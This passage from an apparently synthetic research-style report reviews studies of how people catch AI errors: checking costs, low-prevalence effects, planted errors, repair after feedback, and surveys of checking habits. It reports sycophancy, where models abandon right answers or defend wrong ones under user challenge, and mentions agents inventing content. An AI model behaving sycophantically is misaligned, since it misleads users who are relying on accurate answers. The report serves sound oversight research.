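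Even then, the experts and novices would differ in other ways. A stronger test would start with novices and randomly assign some to training in the subject, some to training in how the AI fails, and some to neither. This comparison was not possible in the trial where every physician had taken 20 hours of AI training.

### How people check different outputs

Depending on the task, a person may be able to check an output using their own knowledge, material at hand, an outside source or a test. Haematologists can use their own knowledge to check a list of suggested diagnoses, which takes little effort if they recognise the disease. A doctor from another specialty may not be able to make the same check.

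More people can check an AI's answer when they have the material they need, but they may not use it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a system that answers questions about academic papers. When its answers included full citations, only one expert deliberately checked them. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. These experts were there to evaluate the system, so ordinary users may check even less.

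Physicians who know no Chinese need outside help to check a Chinese translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 such physicians 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, translated into Chinese by Google Translate. The physicians first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. Then 30 saw a label from software that estimates translation quality, and 35 saw a backtranslation, in which Google Translate had turned the Chinese back into English.

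Quality labels, but not backtranslations, improved physicians' scores on a measure that combines correct decisions with confidence. But physicians were much better at catching dangerous errors with backtranslations. When instructions for taking two antibiotics were mistranslated, 94% of physicians who saw the backtranslation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. The software had given its best label to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians considered at least moderately risky.

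A backtranslation lets physicians apply their medical knowledge to a text they could not otherwise read. But the same system makes both translations and can hide or add an error when translating back, so the backtranslation is not independent evidence. Part of its advantage may also have come from making physicians more suspicious, since those with quality labels did better on adequate translations.

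Running a test can provide evidence that the reader doesn't have to judge by eye, but someone has to choose a useful test. That choice was the main difficulty in the coding-agent experiment, where beginners did worse than advanced programmers. Interpreting the result can be just as hard. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) points out that in machine learning, it is hard to predict how a program's settings will affect its results. A novice who follows a model's advice and gets a poor result may therefore not know which part of the advice was wrong.

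These studies can't show which kind of check works best, because the people and the errors differed as well. Even Liu and colleagues, who gave the same participants three tasks, did not use a common score across them.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

The cost of checking an output matters most in comparison with the cost of doing the task oneself. Let V be the time needed to check an output, D the time needed to do the task oneself, and e the model's error rate. If the check finds every error and the person redoes each wrong output from scratch, using the model saves time when:

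V + e × D < D, or V ÷ D < 1 − e

If a task takes a person an hour and the model is wrong 20% of the time, using the model saves time only if the check takes less than 48 minutes. The average total is 22 minutes with a ten-minute check but 67 with a 55-minute check, so in the second case the person would do better to work alone. They may be tempted to skip the check instead, which saves time but lets the errors through.

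Expertise can lower both V and D. Someone who can do a task in two minutes has little to gain from using a model, even if checking the output is easy. A beginner could save far more time but may be unable to check the output.

The ratio of V to D may help explain why AI has improved some kinds of medical work more than others. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In large randomised trials, AI support increased detection of breast cancers and bowel growths. But in a trial where 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, the median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit, so the effort of checking is only one possible explanation.

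Checking for omissions can take nearly as much work as doing the whole task. A lawyer, for example, can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. People can't use a web search to confirm a fact they didn't think to look for, and a test catches a missing feature only if it uses that feature.

People can also pay less attention to a visible problem when an AI fails to flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The cancers were in the images either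 way, so the readers had the same evidence but less reason to look for it.

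## Studies of natural and rare errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the mistake, where it appeared and how often people saw it. Natural errors are more realistic. They also cluster, because a model that gets a fact wrong for one user will often get it wrong for others who ask the same question.

Planted errors can differ from natural ones in frequency and kind. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested AI models and human readers on sets of reports with 127 planted errors, then looked for errors in 800 consecutive real reports and found 117. This error rate, 14.6%, was lower than in the planted sets, and omissions were the most common kind. The errors were in hospital reports, not AI outputs, but researchers who study AI outputs have the same reason to plant errors densely, which is to get enough cases from a small sample.

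### How many outputs a study needs

To estimate how often people catch errors, researchers need enough occasions on which someone meets one:

Outputs needed = encounters with an error ÷ error rate

A study that needs 60 encounters with errors must have people review about 200 outputs if the model is wrong 30% of the time, but about 3,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. At two minutes per output, the reviewing would take less than seven hours in the first case and 100 hours in the second. Even with 60 encounters, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At an error rate of 2%, about two-thirds of people who reviewed 20 outputs each would encounter no errors.

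Researchers must also check all 3,000 outputs to learn which 60 are wrong. If they mistakenly mark 1% of the correct outputs as errors, they add about 29 false errors to the 60 real ones. Participants who rightly accept those outputs will then appear to have missed errors.

Many researchers compromise by choosing tasks that a model tends to get wrong. The model still makes the mistakes itself, but people encounter them more often than they would in ordinary use.

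### Car buyers and consultants

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length in each of several pairs. Of these, 51 used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, and the others used an ordinary search engine. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. On this pair, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of people using the LLM.

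Nobody in the LLM group who saw the mistake caught it. The model gave 27 people a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The 47% who chose the right car were the other 24, who had received accurate information. Among people who searched once, most of those who got the wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got the right answer had tended to reword it. Everyone who ran four or more searches got accurate figures. Planting the error would have hidden this difference, because everyone would have seen the mistake however they searched. With only 27 people, the true catch rate could be as high as about 13%, and all 27 cases concern one fact about one car.

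In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the tool highlighted in red any number to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the 4Runner question was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked more probable numbers in green. In the experiment with logic questions described earlier, highlighting only made people more cautious. It may work better on numbers because the probability of a number is direct evidence about whether that number is right. But Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search after the first, so people who searched again were likely to recover. An ordinary model might have repeated its mistake.

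Another 2023 experiment gave professionals the material they needed to check the model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports how 373 management consultants decided which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would struggle with it. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the model handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial insight in the interview notes.

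| | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If 84.5% of each group would have been right without GPT-4, using it led about one in six of those consultants to a wrong answer, or about three in ten in the group that also had advice on prompting. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most consultants still chose the right brand, perhaps because they had the interview notes in front of them. These figures count final answers, so they don't measure how many people saw a wrong recommendation and rejected it.

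Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations written with AI as more coherent even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager who received one would have had less reason to question it. The model is now more than three years old, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks current models fail.

### A live assistant with hidden suggestions

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) hid some of an AI assistant's advice to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the cases. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while the assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see its suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and the suggestions were hidden in the other 120. The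 second row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| A right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors made the same mistake as the assistant 57% of the time when they saw its advice, but this overstates how often it misled them. They made the same mistake 40% of the time when the advice was hidden, so seeing it probably added about 17 percentage points. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about as much when the assistant was right, which suggests that the doctors were not good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The adjusted share of consultations in which at least one of the doctor's three permitted diagnoses was correct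 rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.

The evidence of harm is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point difference runs from −2.7 to 36.8. A study would need about 135 wrong suggestions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. That would take about 360 consultations per group if the assistant were wrong 38% of the time, as this one was, and about 2,700 if it were wrong 5% of the time. The error rate was high partly because the researchers chose difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

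### Uneven difficulty and disputed answers

An average catch rate can hide large differences between errors. Kaufman and Murali showed programmers assertions that included real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the researchers chose the mix so that half were wrong. Programmers spotted 49% of the wrong assertions overall, but only 10% for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. For a function that deals with matching parentheses, they spotted 82% but recognised just 18% of the right assertions, so they caught the errors mainly by rejecting most assertions, right or wrong. The average could have been very different with another selection of functions.

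The study also used a selective sample of functions. From 164, the researchers kept 29 that had suitable right and wrong assertions, then dropped three because the code was ambiguous. This made the ground truth more reliable but removed the kind of ambiguity that programmers face at work.

Open-ended answers are even harder to classify. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three members of their own team evaluate answers from four chatbots. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. They also disagreed. When they rated the relevance of one answer about a train journey, one gave it the lowest mark, another the middle mark and the third the highest.

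Some questions rested on false premises, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Google's Gemini said there was no such charter, then listed other changes that UNESCO had made in AI education. None of the evaluators reported a problem. Oliveira and colleagues count this as a missed error because they consider the list speculative and misleading. A reader could reasonably disagree, since Gemini had already corrected the false premise. The study had three evaluators, all of whom knew its purpose, so the results illustrate how length and references can mislead people but not how often they do.

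### Why people may miss more errors when errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift in response bias that can be sensible if misses and false alarms do equal harm.

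*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who label data. As targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. When 10% of the items were targets, the average labeler missed 51.1% of the targets.

Combining several people's judgements did not reduce misses at that rate. If each reviewer misses more than half the errors, a majority vote will usually miss them too. An organisation could instead investigate whenever any reviewer objects. If their misses were unrelated, three reviewers who each miss 51% of errors would all miss the same error about 13% of the time, but together they would raise more false alarms.

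Steady performance can also make people less attentive. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the aircraft's instruments. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures well with either system.

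An assistant that seldom makes mistakes resembles the constant system, and many people use one while doing other work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that arrangements in which a person monitors a system and intervenes only in exceptional cases depend on vigilance that declines. But images and gauges show the evidence directly, whereas the reader of an AI-written report may have to open its sources. The rarity of errors might discourage that extra work even more. A reader who routinely checks every figure might be less affected.

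There is little direct evidence on how the frequency of AI errors affects the share that people catch. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses people's bids to measure how much seeing one, three or five errors reduces their willingness to use an AI tool, rather than how many errors they catch. A direct test would mix the same wrong outputs with different numbers of correct ones, randomly assign reviewers to the mixtures, and compare how many errors they caught.

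### Applying a catch rate to a more reliable model

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in a study where 30% of outputs are wrong, and a company applies the 60% catch rate to a model that is wrong 2% of the time. In 1,000 outputs, it would expect its reviewers to catch 12 of the 20 errors and miss 8. If rarity halves the catch rate to 30%, they will miss 14.

Reviewers who miss 40% of errors would miss 120 in 1,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 30% of the time. A model that is wrong 2% of the time makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, so it leaves fewer errors in the finished work even if people stop checking it. But a company gets into trouble if it still trusts reviewers to catch 60% of errors and gives the more reliable model work in which a single missed error could do great harm.

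Reviewers' objections also become less informative as errors become rarer. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs and catch 60% of wrong ones, their objections are correct 72% of the time when 30% of outputs are wrong, but only 11% of the time when 2% are wrong. This also applies to automated checkers. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 56.5% of the alerts on real reports were correct. Reviewers whose objections are usually wrong may stop raising them.

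The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers are likely to fix obvious mistakes first. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, which may make people more careful than they are at work.

### False threats in airport screening

Real bombs are so rare in airport luggage that managers cannot measure how often screeners would catch them. Many X-ray machines therefore insert images of fictional weapons or bombs into pictures of real bags. The screener either reports the threat or lets the bag pass, and the machine then reveals that the image was false. Managers can then calculate a hit rate for each screener. Screeners also see threats more often, which may help counter the low-prevalence effect.

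An organisation could plant errors in AI drafts in the same way. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 drafts a month, 20 of which contain natural errors. Planting errors in another 30 would raise the error rate from 2% to 5%. The organisation could then estimate the reviewer's hit rate to within about 18 percentage points after a month and about 5 after a year.

The hit rate would apply only to the kinds of error the organisation planted. A reviewer who catches 90% of altered figures may still miss most omissions. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style, just as screeners may recognise images they have seen before. Planted errors also take time to deal with, and they could make reviewers more willing to reject sound drafts.

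Planting errors in documents is also riskier than showing airport screeners false images of bombs, which don't change what is in the bag. A false dose in a medical draft could reach a patient if the reviewer misses it and the software fails to remove it. The organisation might have to keep taking that risk, because any gain in attention may be short-lived. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the effect of a visible failure did not always last.

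## Studies of users correcting a model in conversation

A person who spots a mistake in a chatbot's answer can tell the model about it and ask for another answer. Recovery then depends on both what the person noticed and how the model responds.

### Measuring recovery over several messages

The most basic measure is the share of errors that the model fixes after an objection:

Repair rate = wrong answers put right ÷ wrong answers the user objected to

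Researchers can also count the turns (a user's message and the model's reply) or minutes between the first objection and the first right answer. An average of only the successful repairs leaves out people who gave up. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some participants said they stop giving feedback once an AI has got basic things wrong more than twice. Others said they abandon a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it isn't working.

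A user's correction also has to hold for the rest of the conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined tasks that ten models got right at first but got wrong when the user rejected a proposal or replaced a requirement during the conversation. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the new wrong answers, and the replaced requirement in 31.0%. These figures count any mention, even in an explanation, so the old content did not necessarily cause the error.

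Finally, a revision can introduce new errors. *Seq@K* (2026) found that many revisions addressed all the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had been right. A repair rate alone would count these revisions as successes.

### One mistake, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model for a command to delete inactive accounts from a database. The model leaves out the condition that limits the deletion to inactive accounts, so running the command would delete every account.

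The user could supply the correction ("Delete only accounts marked inactive"), point to the part they suspect is wrong ("The command seems to lack a condition"), or just write "Wrong."

A user who supplies the correction has already detected the error, located it and worked out the repair. If the user only names the suspect part, the model must work out the repair. If the user only writes "Wrong", the model must also find the error, and it may change something that was right. Users who can see that the result is wrong but not why can give only this last kind of feedback.

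In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested all three levels. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on software, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors one at a time by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, or reversing a logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revised the answers with and without feedback.

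| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Supplies the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Supplying the correction eliminated about two-thirds of the errors that Gemini would otherwise have left, while saying only that the answer was wrong eliminated about a quarter. The second result is less certain because the researchers tested each of the two weaker levels of feedback on only 400 altered answers, and the 3.4-point gain is about the size of the margin of error.

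Gemini, rather than users, wrote all the feedback in the table. It was given the error and instructed to imitate a casual, slightly lazy person. Real users, by contrast, sometimes object to things that are right.

A separate part of the study used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen did so in 53% and 26%. These rates are less reliable because an AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint. The judge agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

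### Corrections in real chat logs

Users often comment on a model's answers. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public collections and found feedback in 454 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing models, and 485 from WildChat, where people were using a free chatbot. Feedback included praise, rephrased requests and requests for clarification, so fewer conversations contained a correction.

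Objections are more frequent when people work with coding agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. In sessions with the agent Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, so other users may object less often.

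Users may be more likely to correct errors that are easy to notice. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched sessions with AI agents for wording that signals a correction, and found it in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. About 7,000 corrections concerned lost context, such as something the agent had forgotten, and only 316 concerned made-up content. Users know what they asked for, so they can easily tell when an agent forgets it, but they need outside knowledge to recognise an invented fact. The low count could therefore mean that agents rarely made things up or that users rarely noticed.

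After a user criticises an answer, the model's next answer is often better, but not reliably. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared criticised answers with the ones that followed, using a reward model (a program trained to score answers). The later answer scored higher in 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. Most of these conversations involved models from 2023, and current models may do better.

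A higher score also doesn't prove that the model fixed the problem. On LMSYS, the later answer won only 25% of the time when the reward model could not see the user's feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI judges. In 205 cases where Gemini fixed a planted error only when given feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

### Models that get lost after an early answer

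Some errors begin when a model answers before it has all the information. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model told about the melting last may already have answered three hours, and must discard that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

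Models scored 39% lower on average when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece than when the first message contained everything. They tended to guess missing details, propose a solution too early and then rely on it too much. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1% when it received them one at a time. Restating everything at the end of the piece-by-piece conversation raised the score only to 76.6%, so the earlier exchange still hurt performance after the model had all the information.

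The simulated user supplied new details but never said that an answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models failed to revise their own early assumptions, not that they ignored corrections. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models could solve the tasks but misjudged what the user wanted. They report that a method for correcting these misjudgments substantially reduced the loss in performance.

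Starting a new chat with all the details may therefore work better than arguing with the model. It helps less when the model has the fact itself wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 trivia questions to which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a wrong answer and repeated it when asked again. A fresh chat fixed none of these answers, while giving the model the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

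### Defending errors and abandoning right answers

When a user challenges a model, it can fail by defending a wrong answer, as the model in the survival-ranking experiment was instructed to do, or by abandoning a right one. Researchers call the tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between regressive changes (right to wrong) and progressive changes (wrong to right). A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on regressive changes but would never correct an error.

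Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both by telling small models that their answers to multiple-choice questions seemed wrong and asking whether they were sure. The challenge gave no reason and was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with replies limited to 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words):

| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
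| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in overall accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

With room to reason, the model corrected far more errors. Let a be its accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge helps only if the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c ÷ (c + k), because a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%.

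Even when the challenge raises accuracy, whether the model keeps or changes an answer is weak evidence of whether that answer is right. With long replies, Qwen3-4B was right on 66 of every 100 questions before the challenge. It then corrected about 15 of its 34 errors and abandoned 9 of its 66 right answers. If it never replaced one wrong answer with another, the answers it kept were right 75% of the time and its new answers were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for all answers before the challenge.

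Larger models also differ widely in how they respond to challenges. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models and compared each challenge with a request to answer again, since models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded by redoing the calculation. Under the polite challenges that most often prompted it to show this work, the responses that did so ended with the right answer 85% to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when a user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A recalculation that the user can follow is therefore better evidence that the final answer is right than a changed answer alone.

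But written work can also make an error harder to correct. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer with a full but faulty calculation, challenges were 29 to 41 percentage points less effective at getting the model to abandon the answer than when they gave it only the answer. Sonnet still corrected the faulty calculation in 38% to 57% of its replies to these challenges.

The wording of a challenge also affects whether a model changes its answer. On moral questions, the models most likely to change their answers in response to a contrary opinion were not the ones most likely to do so when the challenge offered no alternative. A model that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when told "I think it's the other one".

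In Tran's experiments, mostly on small models, the answer in the user's message mattered far more than whether the user agreed or objected. Challenges that offered no answer fixed very few errors in Tran's experiments but many in Lee's. The tasks may explain this difference, because a model can work through four options again but can't deduce a trivia fact it hasn't learned. Models also changed many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one, so a model's acceptance of a correction doesn't confirm that the correction is right.

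One retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of persistent trivia errors when it contained the answer, but at most 16% when it did not. Similarly, asking a coding agent to check its own work gives the user no new evidence unless the agent runs a relevant test.

### Errors that nobody questions

Chat logs show when users object to an error, but not whether users who didn't object noticed it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, counts a failure only if the developer visibly corrects or objects to it. A developer who fixes faulty code without comment looks the same in the conversation as one who never notices the fault.

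To find errors that users didn't dispute, researchers must also check the answers users didn't object to. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) did this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. An AI judge decided whether the assistant was right. The table shows how often the user's next message disputed the reply, for real users and for users simulated by GPT-6 Luna.

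| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly agreed with the user | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrongly agreed with the user | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| Rightly disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly disagreed with the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |

Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them than when it was wrong. When it wrongly agreed with them, they had little reason to suspect an error because they held the same mistaken belief. The simulated users often disputed the belief they were supposed to hold, so tests that rely on such simulators could greatly overstate how often people challenge errors.

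The figures leave out people who ended the conversation, some of whom may have noticed the error and looked elsewhere. They also come from conversations about a position the user had stated, so they don't give a general detection rate.

Experiments that supply the feedback begin after someone has noticed a problem. A satisfied user would not even make the request to improve an answer "without feedback", so the 86.3% repair rate does not apply to errors nobody suspects. If users objected to 12 of every 100 wrong answers and the model fixed 96% of those, about 88 errors would remain, minus any that users fixed themselves. Raising the repair rate to 100% would fix less than one more error, while doubling the number of objections would fix about 12 more.

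## Surveys and usage records of checking

People often check a model's answer without telling the model, for example by searching the web, running a test or asking a colleague. Chat logs don't record these checks, but researchers can ask people about them, and workplace software records some of them. Researchers using surveys and usage records seldom know which answers were wrong, so most of these sources measure how often people check, not how often they catch a mistake.

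### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. In the survey, 70% of people thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does.

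Respondents then answered an open-ended question about whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing results with other sources, though others may do this too. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit does not catch plausible errors, such as the wrong cargo figure that misled all 27 car buyers who received it.

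The way researchers group survey answers can make the same behaviour look careful or careless. The security company F-Secure (2026) reports from a consumer survey that 70.1% of respondents check AI output only sometimes, rarely or never, although 89.5% accept at least part of the responsibility for checking. This result could describe the same population as Kelley and colleagues' result, although the two sound contradictory. For example, if 30% of people check often or always, 45% sometimes and 25% rarely or never, then 75% check at least sometimes and 70% check no more than sometimes.

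Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its key findings, as printed in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, include that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI. According to Melbourne Business School, the workplace results come from more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally use AI at work. The 66% is presumably a share of those users, which would be about 38% of all the workers.

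Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job*, reported in Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work. The finding may be weaker than that, because the Australian summary by University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) words the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", which could include someone who skipped a single check. The 56% who reported mistakes could report only those they knew about.

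Surveys about editing produce lower figures. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports a poll by the consultancy EY of more than 15,000 people in 15 countries, in which 19% said they edit what AI produces. The share ranged from 12% in France to 32% in China and India. But someone who checks an answer and finds it right has nothing to edit, and some uses of AI leave no draft to edit. In EY's next survey, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 11% of people said they had let AI refill a shopping cart and make the purchase.

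### Why people skip a check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked people about specific tasks instead of general habits. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, collected 936 examples of tasks from 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants said they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" while using the tool in 555 of the examples, or 59%.

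That figure probably overstates checking, because participants also counted setting a goal or rewording a prompt as critical thinking. The researchers had shown them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have helped them remember doing it or made "yes" seem the better answer. When participants described what they had done, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with an outside source, and 23 mentioned checking the sources the model had cited.

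People were less likely to report thinking critically when they had more confidence in the AI, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with about half the odds. They were more likely to report it when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task, with about 30% higher odds per point. These are correlations, and thinking less critically when confident in the AI may be partly sensible, since people may be confident in it mainly on tasks where it seldom fails.

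The most common reason participants gave for not thinking critically, or for finding it hard, was trust in the AI (83 people), followed by trouble improving a poor answer (72), trouble judging the answer (58), the triviality of the task (55) and lack of time (44). Eleven said it wasn't their job, including one who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team. A survey of individuals would record this as a missing check even if a colleague did it, and would not reveal when everyone on a team assumed someone else had checked.

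*How people check Claude's work*, a September 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is based on 129 interviews. Here too, participants most often named a lack of expertise in the subject as the barrier to checking, although Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. Participants had signed up for a course on using AI and volunteered for an interview, and most used AI daily, so they probably check more than most people do. Claude conducted the interviews, which may have discouraged some criticism of it.

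Interviewees gave 18 accounts of missing an error that Claude had made. Half of the people who gave one said the experience had changed how they work, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. People can describe only the missed errors that someone later discovered, so these accounts are weak evidence of how often the group missed errors.

### Records of AI-drafted messages

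Usage records don't depend on people's memory or their wish to appear careful. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed audit logs, which record what staff do in a patient-record system, for 75 health professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Generative AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response.

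Staff chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of cases where they saw a draft, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the instructions it gave the model.

Staff preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred a warmer tone than physicians did, so the 19.4% is not evidence that staff found errors in the drafts they didn't use. A nurse could also read a draft, close it without pressing the button, and type a new reply that repeats its wrong advice. The log would show a reply written from scratch. To learn whether clinicians avoid bad drafts, researchers must check the drafts for errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* did this and found fewer errors in the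 drafts that clinicians used.

Reading time is also hard to interpret. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found that access to drafts was associated with more time spent reading messages, no change in reply time, and longer replies. The physicians might have spent the extra reading time checking carefully, or they might simply have had more text to read.

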